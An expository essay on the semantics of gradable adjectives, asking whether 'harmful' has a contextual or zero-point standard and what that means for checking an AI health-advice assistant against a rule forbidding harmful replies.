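# Relative and absolute gradable adjectives and the threshold for "harmful"

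## Gradable adjectives, scales and standards

A gradable adjective allows comparison and degree words such as "very". "Tall" and "harmful" are gradable, since one thing can be taller or more harmful than another. "Extinct" is not, because no extinct species is more extinct than another. Linguists divide gradable adjectives by their standard, which is the degree a thing must reach or exceed for the plain adjective to be true of it. The standard for a relative adjective such as "tall" depends on context, so a height that makes a six-year-old tall does not make a basketball player tall. The standard for an absolute adjective is an end of the scale. For example, a rod is bent if it has any bend at all and straight only if it has none.

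The division matters for anyone who writes a rule against harmful things. If "harmful" works like "bent", any harm above zero makes a thing harmful. If it works like "tall", the harm has to reach an amount that varies with the situation, so two people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether a thing breaks the rule. Developers of AI systems write such rules about what their systems may produce, and someone has to check whether the systems follow them.

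### Degrees, scales and measure functions

A degree is an amount of a property, such as a height of 1.80 metres. *Measurement scales in natural language* (Solt 2014), an overview of linguistic research on the subject, describes a scale as a set of degrees together with an ordering of them and a dimension such as height, weight or cost. A measure function gives each thing its degree on the scale. The measure function for "tall" takes a person and returns that person's height. For "harmful" the function is h, and h(x) is the harm of x.

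"Tall" and "expensive" differ in their dimension. Some adjectives leave the dimension open. Kennedy and McNally observe in *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates* that "long" can measure distance or time, depending on the context. "Harmful" seems open in the same way, since bad advice can damage people's health, lose them money or waste their time. "Tall" and "short" have the same dimension, height, but opposite orderings, so Anna is taller than Zoe exactly when Zoe is shorter than Anna.

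Scales also differ in how much arithmetic they support. "Taller" requires only a ranking. Saying that one building is 695 feet taller than another also requires meaningful distances between degrees, and "twice as tall" requires a non-arbitrary zero as well. Solt points out that everyday words do not fit these distinctions neatly. People call someone twice as beautiful as someone else, but "2.14 times as beautiful" sounds absurd, apparently because beauty has no unit. Harm has no everyday unit either, so a rule that puts a number on harm must first choose one.

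### The positive form and its standard

An adjective without a comparative or a degree word is in the positive form, as in "this reply is harmful." The comparative "this reply is more harmful than that one" is true if h(x) > h(y), where h(x) and h(y) are the two replies' degrees of harmfulness. Those two measurements are enough to determine whether it is true. "This reply is harmful" involves only h(x) and doesn't specify a value to compare it with.

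Kennedy and McNally trace the missing piece to the grammar. On their analysis a gradable adjective expresses a relation between things and degrees, and the words around it normally pin the degree down: "six feet" does so in "six feet tall", and "than Lee" in "taller than Lee". The positive form has no audible word for the job. They therefore assume a silent element, written *pos*, that brings in a standard. Kennedy, in *Vagueness and Grammar*, an article of 2007 that much of the later literature takes as its starting point, gives the positive form this condition:

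g(x) ≥ s(g)

Here g is the adjective's measure function and g(x) is the degree of x. The function s takes g and returns a degree, the standard. The standard depends on the adjective, because a standard for height can't be applied to cost, and with relative adjectives it also depends on the context. For "harmful" the condition becomes h(x) ≥ s(h). The degree h(x) can be measured exactly even when s(h) is unknown.

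Context often affects the standard through a comparison class, the set of things speakers use to set it. Kennedy and McNally illustrate this with the Mars Pathfinder mission. The mission was cheap among missions to outer space, so "the Mars Pathfinder mission was expensive" is false in a conversation about space budgets. The same sentence is true in a conversation about things named "Pathfinder", which include compasses, mountain bikes and sport utility vehicles, even though the mission's cost is the same.

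In *The Sorites Paradox in Linguistics*, a later overview, Kennedy argues that s does not simply return the average of the comparison class, although Kennedy and McNally had assumed a norm or average for relative adjectives. Suppose Kim is 90 centimetres tall and Lee is 89.5. "Kim is taller than Lee" is true, but "Kim is tall compared to Lee" sounds strange. An average doesn't explain the strangeness, because if the class contains only these two children, the average is 89.75 centimetres and Kim exceeds it. Kennedy proposes that the standard is a degree that "stands out" for the kind of scale in question, and a difference of half a centimetre does not stand out. This fits the way people talk better than an average does, but it is much harder to calculate, since there is no formula for how far something must rise above its surroundings to stand out.

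This makes relative adjectives vague. They have borderline cases, where a speaker who knows all the measurements still hesitates, and a small difference in measurement never seems to decide whether the adjective applies. Morzycki (2013) illustrates this with a bet in *Vagueness, Degrees, and Gradable Predicates*, a draft textbook chapter. It would be quite reasonable to bet on whether a stranger who has not yet walked in is six feet tall, but no reasonable person would bet on whether the stranger is tall, because the two sides would have no objective way to settle it.

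Some linguists, including Klein (1980), do not build the meaning of these words from degrees. They start from the vague positive form and derive the comparative from it. On this account, Kim is taller than Lee if there is some comparison class in which "tall" is true of Kim and false of Lee. Kennedy objects that such a class would then have to exist for the two children above, so it should also be available for interpreting "tall compared to Lee". The degree-based account has a problem too, because no known language requires speakers to pronounce *pos*, and Kennedy concedes that nobody has explained why. The choice between the accounts matters little for the threshold of "harmful", since both need context to supply something before the positive form of a relative adjective can be true or false.

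A more serious reservation is that "more harmful than" may be vague. Kennedy claims that comparatives are not vague for adjectives with a single dimension, but finds this less clear for words such as "clever" and "good", which draw on several. "Harmful" may also draw on several. If one piece of advice makes people ill and another runs them into debt, deciding which is more harmful still requires no threshold, but it does require some way of weighing illness against debt.

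### Standards at the end of a scale

With "bent" and "straight" the context has much less to do. Kennedy and McNally give absolute adjectives two conditions, in which S stands for the scale of the adjective:

- minimum-standard adjectives, such as "bent": g(x) > min(S)
- maximum-standard adjectives, such as "straight": g(x) = max(S)

A rod is bent if it has more than the lowest degree of bend and straight if it has the highest degree of straightness, regardless of how bent other rods are. Some authors use the terms "partial" and "total" for roughly the classes that include "bent" and "straight", respectively.

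The condition for "bent" uses > rather than ≥, for a reason that also applies to harm. Many scales are plausibly dense, which means that between any two degrees there is a third. A dense scale has no smallest amount of bend above zero, so there is no first degree at which a rod counts as bent. The condition can only require that the rod's degree of bend be greater than zero.

"Bent" and "straight" order the same scale in opposite directions. Zero bend is the lowest degree for "bent" and the highest for "straight", so a rod that is not bent is straight, and no rod falls between the two. By contrast, "large" and "small" each have their own contextual standard. The two standards need not meet, and a medium-sized door is neither large nor small.

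People call rods straight although hardly any rod is perfectly straight, and they call a theatre empty when a handful of people have turned up. Kennedy and McNally regard such talk as imprecision, the loose use of an expression that still has an exact standard. The sentence about the theatre is strictly false, but close enough to the truth for the purpose. Imprecision is easy to mistake for vagueness, and Morzycki's bet illustrates the difference. If the stranger turns out to be a tiny fraction of an inch short of six feet, refusing to pay is pedantic but not wrong, because "six feet" specifies an exact height. "Tall" is vague, so a dispute over whether someone is tall may have no exact answer.

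An adjective can have a standard at an end point only if its scale has one. Kennedy and McNally represent degrees as numbers between 0 and 1 and distinguish four types of scale. A round bracket means the scale lacks that end, and a square bracket means the scale includes it.

| Type of scale | Degrees | Example pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Open | (0, 1) | tall / short, deep / shallow |
| Closed below | [0, 1) | bent / straight, loud / quiet |
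| Closed above | (0, 1] | pure / impure, certain / uncertain |
| Closed at both ends | [0, 1] | full / empty, visible / invisible |

The table classifies each pair by the word on the left. The scale for the word on the right is reversed, so its upper and lower ends are swapped, and the scale of "straight" is therefore closed above. This is why Solt, who gives one word for each type, can list "rough" as closed below and its opposite "smooth" as closed above.

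An adjective with an open scale has to be relative because its scale has no end point to use as a standard. Adjectives with closed scales usually take an end point as their standard, which Kennedy attributes to a general preference for relying on fixed meaning rather than context.

"Tall" and "expensive" have open scales, even though a height of zero is easy to imagine and plenty of things cost nothing. Kennedy and McNally address this objection by treating the degree words that an adjective and its opposite accept as evidence of whether the scale has a minimum or maximum. For "expensive", these words indicate neither. A zero on the measuring instrument therefore does not guarantee a lowest degree on the adjective's scale. Similarly, the fact that some replies cause no harm does not by itself put "harmful" in the same class as "bent".

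### Five replies from a health-advice assistant

An invented case shows how the two kinds of standard apply to "harmful". An AI health-advice assistant can give five different replies to the same question. The harm of each reply, h, is the number of days of illness it causes per 10,000 users. The zero point of h depends on a baseline, which is the outcome that we compare with what actually happened. For now, h is zero when the reply causes no additional days of illness.

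On the any-harm reading, "harmful" is a minimum-standard adjective, so a reply is harmful if h(x) > 0. On the contextual reading, a reply is harmful if h(x) reaches a standard that the context sets, here 10 days. In the last column of the table, "harmless" is a maximum-standard adjective, true only of replies that cause no harm.

| Reply | h | Harmful if any harm counts? | Harmful with a standard of 10? | Harmless? |
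|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | no | no | yes |
| B | 0.1 | yes | no | no |
| C | 2 | yes | no | no |
| D | 30 | yes | yes | no |
| E | 900 | yes | yes | no |

The two readings agree on A, D and E and disagree on B and C. Reply B causes one day of illness per 100,000 users, which many people would not think worth mentioning. On the any-harm reading it still counts as "harmful", as does reply E, which causes nine thousand times as much. Comparisons depend only on h, so on either reading C is more harmful than B, and D is fifteen times as harmful as C.

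The standard of 10 is invented, as are the replies. A different context could change the standard without changing any value of h. In a hospital ward full of frail patients, the standard might be 1, and then C would be harmful. Among remedies that everyone knows to be risky, it might be 50, and then D would not be harmful.

If any amount of harm makes a reply harmful, every reply is either harmful or harmless, just as every rod is either bent or straight. Reply A is then harmless and the rest are harmful. If the standard for "harmful" is 10, however, B and C are neither harmful nor harmless. There is a similar gap between "large" and "small", but context sets both edges of that gap. Here context sets only the upper edge, and the lower edge is the zero of the scale. A developer who truthfully denies that reply C is harmful has therefore not shown that it is harmless.

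A specification states precisely what a system must do, so that someone can check the system against it. Suppose it contains the sentence "the assistant gives no harmful replies", and the assistant gives reply C. A checker who knows that h(C) is exactly 2 still cannot reach a verdict without the standard, because the assistant passes if the standard is 10 and fails if any harm counts. The standard is still needed when the theory is written as code. *Kennedy's Measure Function Approach*, one such version, pairs scales closed below with their minimum and scales closed above or at both ends with their maximum, but for open scales it has only the label "contextual", where a checker would need a number.

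## What fixes the standard

A checker who lacks the standard s(h) needs to know where speakers get it. Four accounts give different answers, and they differ most over adjectives whose scale starts at zero. Kennedy puts the standard at zero. Rotstein and Winter also start there but let context move the standard up the scale. Sassoon and Toledo make it depend on a comparison class, which may consist of other states of the same thing. Lassiter and Goodman propose that listeners infer it from how common each degree is. To apply all four to "harmful", we can assume for now that the lowest degree on its scale is zero harm.

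### Interpretive Economy

In Kennedy's account, the standard is a degree that stands out. No degree on the scale of height stands out by itself, so speakers rely on context to set the standard. A scale with a lowest degree has a natural transition from having none of a property to having some. For example, a rod with a slight bend stands out from a rod with none. A scale with a highest degree has a natural transition from less than the maximum to the maximum.

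This does not yet explain why speakers have to use the transition. They could agree to call a rod "bent" only if it bends more than most rods do. Kennedy excludes this with a principle he calls Interpretive Economy: the conventional meanings of the words should contribute as much as possible to the truth conditions of the sentence. An adjective's scale belongs to its conventional meaning, and a comparison class does not. Finding the standard then takes at most two steps:

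1. If the scale has an end point, use the natural transition at that end.
2. If it has none, use a degree that stands out in the context.

For "harmful", the search ends at step 1, which gives the any-harm reading. The verdict on each health-advice reply then stays the same, even if the patients are frail or the comparison is with risky remedies.

A scale with two end points has two natural transitions, and the principle does not determine which one is the standard. Kennedy's example is "open". An airlock that is open even a crack is open enough to let the air out of a spaceship's cabin. But if a ship cannot leave its station until the space door is open, the door has to be open all the way. Context determines which end sets the standard, but it cannot put the standard somewhere in between. "Harmful" would have the same two possible standards only if there were a greatest possible harm, and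 even then few people would reserve the word for it.

Kennedy acknowledges that "bald" is an exception. "Completely bald" makes sense and means having no hair, so the scale has a top, and Interpretive Economy should restrict the word to people without a single hair. In practice, speakers call a man with a fringe of hair bald, and nobody can say how many hairs make the difference. An end point on the scale therefore does not guarantee that the standard is at that end. The any-harm reading needs evidence from how people use "harmful", beyond the fact that harm can be zero.

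### Standards that context can move

Rotstein and Winter (2004), in *Total Adjectives vs. Partial Adjectives*, study pairs such as "dirty" and "clean", in which the partial adjective ("dirty") describes the presence of something and the total adjective ("clean") describes its absence. Their theory has two points to set, while Kennedy's has one. The first is the lower bound of the scale for "dirty", which is the least dirt that matters in the situation. The standard for "clean" is always at that bound. The second is the standard for "dirty", which can be at the bound or anywhere above it.

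The lower bound depends on context. Someone dressing for a special occasion regards a cloth as free of dirt if it has no visible spots, but a nurse who wants to use the same cloth as a bandage regards it as free of dirt only if it is sterile. In the first situation the lower bound is well above zero dirt, since the cloth may be covered in bacteria.

The standard for "dirty" can move independently of the lower bound. Rotstein and Winter describe a glass with small spots on it. It is certainly not clean, but the speaker is willing to drink from it and does not consider it really dirty. Their evidence for this middle ground comes from the word "almost", which on their analysis picks out a short stretch of the scale just below the adjective's standard. "Almost clean" makes sense in any context, because a dirty glass can always come close to being clean. "Almost dirty" makes sense only if there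 is room between the lower bound and the standard for "dirty", which is where the spotted glass falls. "Almost incomplete" never makes sense, because whatever is not complete is incomplete, so there is no room in between.

"The towel is almost wet" sounds strange without a supporting context. Rotstein and Winter conclude that the standard of a partial adjective is at the lower bound by default and that it takes context to raise it. Inferences also support this default. "John is not sick; therefore, he is healthy" sounds natural, whereas "John is not tall; therefore, he is short" does not. Without other information, people assume there is no gap between sick and healthy, although someone with a slight cold who still intends to go to work may be neither.

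By default, "harmful" has the any-harm reading, as on Kennedy's account, but context can change this in two ways. The table applies both to three of the health-advice replies, using invented numbers. Here, a reply is harmful if its harm exceeds the standard and harmless if its harm is at or below the lower bound.

| Setting | Lower bound | Standard | B (h = 0.1) | C (h = 2) | D (h = 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
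| Default | 0 | 0 | harmful | harmful | harmful |
| Context raises the lower bound | 1 | 1 | harmless | harmful | harmful |
| Context raises the standard | 0 | 10 | neither | neither | harmful |

A person who denies that reply B is harmful could be moving either the lower bound or the standard. If the lower bound is 1, a tenth of a day of illness counts as no harm, so B is harmless. If the standard is 10 and the lower bound is still 0, B does some harm but not enough to be harmful, and calling it harmless would be false.

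Comparisons are a problem for this theory. Rotstein and Winter give each adjective its own scale, and a clean shirt is not on the scale of dirt, so it should be impossible to compare its dirtiness with another shirt's. But Kennedy pointed out to them that "the red shirt is dirtier than the blue shirt" seems true if the red shirt is dirty and the blue one is clean. They reply that the sentence, said without preparation, suggests that both shirts are dirty, and that the standard for cleanliness may shift when someone says it. They concede that this needs further evidence.

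The problem is more serious with harm, because people routinely measure harm by comparing an outcome with a harmless one. "Reply D is more harmful than reply A" looks plainly true even though A does no harm. But a movable standard doesn't require separate scales. Rotstein and Winter note that a single scale with a special point, where the lack of dirt begins, could express the same relation between the two adjectives. A theory of "harmful" can therefore keep zero on the scale and still let the standard move.

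### Other things, or other states of the same thing

Some contexts have no effect on the standard, which is puzzling if context can put it anywhere. "John is tall for a ten-year-old" is fine, but "this shirt is dirty for a T-shirt" is odd, although both name a comparison class. Sassoon and Toledo raise this objection to Rotstein and Winter in *Absolute and Relative Adjectives and their Comparison Classes*, a manuscript that extends their 2011 article. They also argue against Kennedy that the standards for "clean" and "full" plainly vary. A clean kitchen knife may not be clean enough for surgery, and people call a wine glass full when the wine reaches about halfway.

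Sassoon and Toledo propose that every gradable adjective has a comparison class, but they distinguish two kinds. For "tall", the class contains different individuals. If Galit and Assaf belong to the class for "tall for a two-year-old", only their heights at the age of two count. For "dirty", the class contains the same individual in other possible states, called its counterparts. People judge whether a shirt is dirty by picturing the same shirt with more or less dirt on it. This explains why "dirty for a T-shirt" is odd, since the comparison is with other shirts, and why "full for this restaurant" is acceptable, since the comparison is with the same restaurant on other evenings.

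Sassoon and Toledo then apply Kennedy's economy principle to the class, where he applied it to the whole scale. Let C be the comparison class for x, and let g be the adjective's measure function. The positive form is true of x under these conditions:

- partial adjectives, such as "dirty": g(x) > g(y) for at least one y in C
- total adjectives, such as "full": g(x) ≥ g(y) for every y in C
- relative adjectives, such as "tall": g(x) > s(C), where s(C) is a standard somewhere in the middle of the class

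Anything that exceeds at least one member of the class C exceeds its lowest member, so a partial adjective has its standard at the lowest degree in C. Only normal states of a thing belong to C. Surgical instruments are normally sterile and kitchen knives are not, so a scalpel must be cleaner than a bread knife to count as "clean". The same approach explains why "tall" is relative even though the scale of height has a zero. No child is close to zero height, and children's heights have no obvious upper or lower limit, so the class contains no end point that speakers could use as a standard.

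On this account, the threshold for "harmful" is the lowest degree of harm in the class. Suppose a drug normally causes at least one day of nausea, and C contains the ways a course of it normally goes. The lowest degree in C is then one day. A course that causes exactly one day of nausea is not harmful, even though its harm is above zero, while a course that causes three days is. If another drug normally has no side effects, the lowest degree in its class is zero, and a single day of nausea makes a course of it harmful. Unavoidable harm therefore doesn't count towards the judgement, whereas on Kennedy's account it always does.

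Sassoon and Toledo also allow two readings of a sentence such as "x is dirtier than y". One compares the amounts of dirt directly, and the other compares how dirty each is relative to its own usual range. In their example, an espresso cup in Italy filled as far as it ever is holds less than a half-filled tea cup. The espresso cup is "less full" if speakers compare the amounts of liquid, but not if they compare each cup with what it normally holds. If "more harmful" also has the second reading, h(x) and h(y) are not always enough to settle a comparison. A drug that causes three days of nausea where one is normal could count as more harmful than a drug that causes four where four are normal.

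However, "harmful" may not compare a thing with itself. Sassoon and Toledo associate classes of counterparts with passing states, such as being dirty, and classes of other individuals with lasting traits, such as being tall. "This mushroom is harmful" seems to describe a lasting trait, so the class would contain other mushrooms, and since many of them do no harm, its lowest degree would be zero after all. Economy would favour that end point as the standard unless "harmful", like "tall", has a convention of using the middle of the class. A man's brothers include a shortest and a tallest, yet "tall relative to his brothers" means neither "taller than the shortest" nor "as tall as the tallest". The theory therefore gives a definite standard for "harmful" only once we know which convention the word follows.

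The standard also depends on which states count as normal and so belong to C. World knowledge and the purposes of the conversation determine this, but Sassoon and Toledo give no procedure for listing those states. If patients come to regard a day of nausea as normal for every drug, the standard rises, and the theory gives no grounds for calling them wrong to have got used to it.

### Inferring the standard from how common harm is

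*Fixing free parameters*, an introduction to probabilistic models of language, criticises theories of the threshold in general for failing to explain how context sets it. Lassiter and Goodman (2017) propose a mechanism in *Adjectival vagueness in a Bayesian model of interpretation*. A listener who hears "harmful" is uncertain about two things, the degree of harm and the threshold, and infers both together. Linglib, an online library that restates linguistic analyses as code, gives their rule in a general form. For "harmful" it becomes:

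P(h, θ | "harmful") ∝ P_S("harmful" | h, θ) · P(h) · P(θ)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". P(h) is how common harm of degree h is. P(θ) is the weight the listener gives to each possible threshold θ before hearing anything. P_S is the probability that a sensible speaker would call something with degree of harm h "harmful" if the threshold were θ. In this model, "harmful" is true of anything whose degree of harm exceeds θ, so θ = 0 is the reading on which any harm counts.

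In an invented example of this inference, harm has four degrees, 0, 1, 2 and 3. The listener gives equal weight to three possible thresholds, 0, 1 and 2. The speaker can either say "harmful" or stay silent.

Let Z(θ) be the probability that harm exceeds the threshold θ. A listener who knows θ and takes "harmful" literally rules out every degree of harm at or below θ, and each remaining degree becomes 1/Z(θ) times as probable as before. The smaller Z(θ) is, the more the listener learns from the word.

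Next, the speaker weighs this information against the cost of speaking, c. A number α, called the rationality of the speaker, measures how reliably the speaker picks the better option. Silence costs nothing and tells the listener nothing. The speaker's probability of saying "harmful" then turns out to be the same for every degree above θ:

P_S = 1 / (1 + exp(αc) · Z(θ)^α)

Finally, the listener adds up the degrees above θ, which together have probability Z(θ). Because the thresholds started with equal weight, P(θ) cancels out:

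P(θ | "harmful") ∝ Z(θ) / (1 + exp(αc) · Z(θ)^α)

With a rationality of α = 4 and a cost of c = 0.5, exp(αc) is e², or about 7.39. The table compares a situation where harm is rare, with probabilities 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 for the four degrees, and one where it is common, with probabilities 0.05, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.20. Each weight is the right-hand side of the last formula, and each share is that weight divided by the sum of the three weights.

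| θ | Z(θ), harm rare | Weight | Share | Z(θ), harm common | Weight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.0999 | 67% | 0.95 | 0.1354 | 22% |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.0400 | 27% | 0.65 | 0.2803 | 46% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0100 | 7% | 0.20 | 0.1977 | 32% |

When harm is rare, "harmful" excludes 90% of cases even at the lowest threshold. That makes it informative enough that the speaker would almost certainly use it whenever it was true, whichever threshold applied. The weights are therefore nearly proportional to Z(θ), or 10 to 4 to 1, and threshold 0 gets two thirds of the total. When harm is common, a threshold of 0 makes the word true of 95% of cases, and so uninformative that the speaker would use it only about 14% of the time. A listener who hears it therefore concludes that the speaker probably had a higher threshold in mind.

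A thing with harm of degree 1 is harmful only if the threshold is 0, so the listener is 67% confident that "harmful" applies to it in one situation and 22% confident in the other, although it does the same harm in both. This is plausible as a description of how people talk, but it would be awkward in a rule, because a reply could stop counting as harmful merely because other replies had got worse.

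These figures depend on the model's assumptions. Without a penalty for speaking, the share of threshold 0 stays at 67% where harm is rare but rises from 22% to 41% where it is common. The figures also depend on which thresholds the model allows. On a dense scale, zero is one of infinitely many possible thresholds, and its share is nil unless the listener gives it special weight in advance. Without that weight, the model predicts a threshold close to zero where harm is rare, which is not quite the any-harm reading. Kennedy's natural transition could justify the special weight, but that would add his account to the model without deriving it from the distribution.

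### Imprecision

Kennedy can attribute contextual variation in people's use of "clean" or "full" to loose speech. To tell loose talk from a contextual standard, he asks whether the adjective can be used exactly in a natural context. An engineer can sensibly say that the rod for an antenna needs to be straight and that this one won't work because it has a one-millimetre bend. But it would be baffling to say that the rod needs to be long and that this one won't work because it is one millimetre short of being long. Unlike "long", "straight" has an exact standard that speakers can return to when precision matters.

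In *Pragmatic Halos*, Lasersohn (1999) places a halo around the exact meaning of an expression, a set of alternatives that differ from it only in ways the speakers can ignore. If Mary arrived at one minute past three, "Mary arrived at three o'clock" is false, but people accept it as close enough to the truth because one minute past three is in the halo of "three o'clock". Adding "exactly" shrinks the halo without changing the time that "three o'clock" refers to.

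Philosophers have disagreed about whether it is false to call a road with tiny bumps "flat". Sassoon and Toledo contrast Peter Unger, who holds that people who call a road flat are generally saying something false, with David Lewis, who holds that "flat" means having no bumps except the ones we are ignoring. On Lewis's view, the road is flat in most conversations. This brings loose talk much closer to a contextual standard, because context then affects whether the sentence is true, not just whether it is acceptable. Sassoon and Toledo place Rotstein and Winter on Lewis's side.

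The linguistic evidence is mixed. Sassoon and Toledo find it natural to say that the gas tank is full but not completely full yet, because you can still top it off. This would be contradictory if "full" meant completely full. They do find it contradictory, however, to say that the tank is empty but still has a few drops in it, as one would expect if the standard were exact. Order also matters. "Both towels are clean, but the red one is cleaner than the blue one" sounds fine to them, but "the red towel is cleaner than the blue one, but both are clean" does not. This may be because the comparison draws attention to small traces of dirt, which are then hard to ignore again. That explanation would fit an account based on imprecision, although a shifting standard could produce the same effect.

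Leffel, Xiang and Kennedy (2016), in *Imprecision is pragmatic*, studied how people process descriptions while working out what the descriptions refer to. They interpret their results as support for two separate thresholds. An absolute adjective's meaning fixes one at the end of its scale. The other comes from general language use and specifies how far speakers may deviate from the literal meaning. This favours Kennedy's and Lasersohn's accounts over those that attribute all the variation to the standard. It is relevant to "harmful" only if "harmful" is an absolute adjective.

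Suppose that "harmful" is an absolute adjective with its standard at zero. Loose talk then mainly affects denials. Reply B causes a little illness, so "reply B is harmful" is strictly true, even if most people would not bother to say it. "Reply B is not harmful" and "reply B is harmless" are strictly false, but they may be close enough to the truth for most purposes.

A rule can allow for this by adding a tolerance, a permitted deviation from an exact requirement. The word is used differently in work on vagueness. Van Rooij explains in *Vagueness and linguistics* that an expression such as "tall" has a tolerant meaning if it is insensitive to small changes in the things it applies to. But a tolerance in a rule has a definite limit, so a small change can take a thing across it.

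Two rules for the health-advice assistant can contain the same number and still differ on whether B is harmful. The first requires replies to do no harm, with a tolerance for anything under 1 day of illness per 10,000 users. The second requires their harm to be below a standard of 1 day. Both rules allow replies A and B and exclude C, D and E, and they would give the same verdicts for any value of h. But B is harmful under the first rule, and allowed only because its harm is within the tolerance, while under the second it is not harmful. A critic who points out that B makes somebody ill has therefore found a real deviation from the first requirement, however small, but nothing wrong under the second.

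A demand for precision also affects the two rules differently. When more is at stake, a developer can shrink the tolerance, ultimately to a requirement of no harm at all, which B fails. A contextual standard has no such built-in limit. Making it more precise might mean stating it as 1.00 days, which B would pass as easily as before, whereas lowering it to zero would change the requirement.

The two kinds of standard also need different justifications. For a tolerance, the developer has to argue that a reply with that much harm is close enough to a harmless one for the purpose at hand. A contextual standard can be much higher. Among risky remedies, it might be 50 days of illness per 10,000 users, which a developer could defend by comparing it with the other remedies, but not by arguing that it is practically the same as none.

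### Evidence that would decide between the accounts

*Online Processing of Relative vs. Absolute Adjectives*, the summary of a study that tracked listeners' eye movements, treats it as an open question whether the same factors make "big" and "straight" depend on context. On one view, both words require speakers to find a comparison class. On the other, "straight" has a fixed standard at the end of its scale, and the variation comes from reasoning about how precise the speaker means to be. The answer might be different for "harmful" than for "straight", so it would help to test "harmful" directly.

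Some people who know exactly what reply B does will say that it is not harmful. One test would be to ask them to speak strictly. If they withdraw the statement, they were probably speaking loosely, as Kennedy's account implies. If they answer that the reply does a little harm but not enough to be harmful, they have a standard above zero, as Rotstein and Winter allow. They should then also accept "almost harmful" for a reply that causes 9 days of illness per 10,000 users, once they know that the standard is 10. Withdrawing the statement would be less conclusive than a refusal to withdraw it, because the request to speak strictly itself changes the context and might lower a movable standard.

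Another test would keep reply C the same and change the other replies. One group would see C among mostly harmless replies, and another would see it among replies that nearly all do some harm. On the Bayesian account, the second group should be less willing to call C harmful. On Kennedy's account, C is strictly harmful for both groups, and any difference should disappear when precision matters. Sassoon and Toledo would expect little difference if "harmful" compares a thing with its own other states. They would expect a larger difference if researchers changed what is normal for the thing itself, for instance by telling people that the drug always causes a day of nausea.

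A difference between the groups would not refute Kennedy, though, because he too expects the standard for "harmful" to vary with the comparison class if it is a relative adjective. The test therefore also needs an adjective whose standard he places at zero, such as "bent". If people in a workshop full of bent rods require more bend before they call a rod "bent", even when they are speaking strictly, that would be evidence against his account. If only the judgements about "harmful" change, the more likely explanation is that "harmful" is a relative adjective like "tall".

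## Is "harmful" relative or absolute?

Linguists usually classify an adjective by putting it into test sentences and judging whether they sound natural, odd or contradictory. Some tests show whether the adjective's scale has an end point. Others show where on the scale the standard lies, which matters more for a rule against harmful replies. The verdicts below on sentences about harm describe how constructed sentences sound, not how often people say such things, and some speakers will disagree with them.

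### Degree words

"Completely", "fully" and "perfectly" refer to the top of a scale, so they combine with "straight" but not with "tall". The top of the scale for "straight" is the bottom of the scale for "bent", so "completely straight" is evidence that the scale for "bent" has a bottom. "Completely harmless" also sounds natural, while "completely harmful" sounds odd. By this test, the scale for "harmful" has a bottom but no top, like the scale for "bent".

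"Completely" and "totally" can mark the end point of a scale, but they can also mean little more than "very". Kennedy and McNally separate the two uses by adding a second clause. "The line is totally straight, though you can make it straighter" is a contradiction, but a person can be totally intrigued by bowling and have a friend who is even more intrigued. "This reply is completely harmless, though you could make it less harmful" sounds contradictory, so "completely" seems to mark an end point there, at zero harm.

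Doctors also use scales of harm that start at zero. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians rated the potential harm of medical decisions on a World Health Organization scale with five classes. The lowest is "none", which means no symptoms and no treatment, and the next is "mild". The highest is "death", which is arguably the greatest harm a patient can suffer. Yet nobody would use "completely harmful" to mean "fatal".

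"Slightly", by contrast, sounds natural with "bent" and "dirty" and odd with "tall". Solt (2012) finds it odd with "clean" and "dry" as well. "Slightly harmful" sounds natural and "slightly harmless" sounds odd, so "harmful" and "harmless" behave like "dirty" and "clean". "Very harmful" doesn't help classify the word, because "very" combines with both "tall" and "dirty".

Rotstein and Winter use "almost" to test whether there is a gap between the bottom of the scale and the standard. "Almost harmless" is fine, but "almost harmful" sounds odd for a reply that causes people a few days of illness, unless everyone knows that the limit is 10 days. Examples about doses can mislead, because "nine tablets is almost harmful" may mean that the tenth tablet would start to do harm, in which case nine tablets do none. The distance is then measured in tablets and isn't evidence of a gap on the scale of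 harm.

"Half" and "mostly" should require a scale with two ends, because Kennedy and McNally define them by comparing the distance to the top with the distance to the bottom. "Half harmful" is odd, but "mostly harmless" is familiar from Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, in which a guidebook's entry on the Earth changes from "Harmless" to "Mostly harmless". The joke depends on the second description being weaker than the first, which fits a maximum standard for "harmless". If there is no greatest harm, "mostly" can't measure a distance along the scale, and it more likely means "in most respects" or "on most occasions".

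### The objection from "slightly cheap"

Wellwood (2020), in *Interpreting Degree Semantics*, questions what is shown by tests such as whether an adjective can follow "slightly". "Slightly bent" is natural, but "slightly cheap" is odd unless it means "slightly too cheap". The usual explanation is that the scale of "cheap" has no lowest degree, but a price can be zero. If the test gives the wrong result for price, it could also do so for harm.

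"Slightly expensive" and "completely inexpensive" are better examples for this objection than "slightly cheap", and Kennedy agrees that both are odd. Lassiter observes that "this pizza is completely inexpensive" ought to mean that the pizza is free, but it doesn't. "Cheap" reverses the scale of "expensive", so a free pizza has the highest degree of cheapness. "Slightly cheap" should therefore be odd for the same reason as "slightly clean", even if the scale includes a price of zero.

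Kennedy replies that a word's scale may differ from our intuitions about the property it measures, and another linguist, Klecha, sees no reason to expect the two to match. Wellwood wants a theory to do more than describe the world as people talk about it. She wants independent evidence of what the words are about, since otherwise nobody can check whether the theory is true.

The objection weakens the result for "harmful" less than it first seems to. The degree words indicate a zero for harm but not for price, even though price appears to have one. Lassiter concludes that if "completely" combines with an adjective in its literal sense, the scale has an end point, but that "completely" may sound wrong even when the scale has one. On this view, "completely harmless" is still good evidence that the scale of harm has an end point.

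"Slightly harmful" is weaker evidence. *Zero or minimum degree?* (Qing) cites an analyst's prediction that a company would become "slightly profitable". Companies can also lose money, so on Qing's analysis the scale of profit continues below zero and has no lowest degree. "Slightly" then requires an exact standard, such as zero, but not a lowest degree. *On Degree Minimizers in Spanish* (Gumiel-Molina, Moreno-Quibén and Pérez-Jiménez) proposes that the Spanish equivalent, "ligeramente", makes speakers consider finer differences of degree. If "slightly" does the same, it could draw attention to small harms that people ignore when they say "harmful" on its own. "Slightly harmful" would then show that "harmful" can have a standard of zero, but not that it always does.

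### Denying that something is harmful

Kennedy and McNally consider it contradictory to say "My hands are not wet, but there is some water on them." "Wet" is a minimum-standard adjective, so denying it means denying that there is any of the property at all. "Tall" is a relative adjective, so it is consistent to say that Sam is not tall but has a normal height for his age. Denying "tall" means only that his height falls short of the standard.

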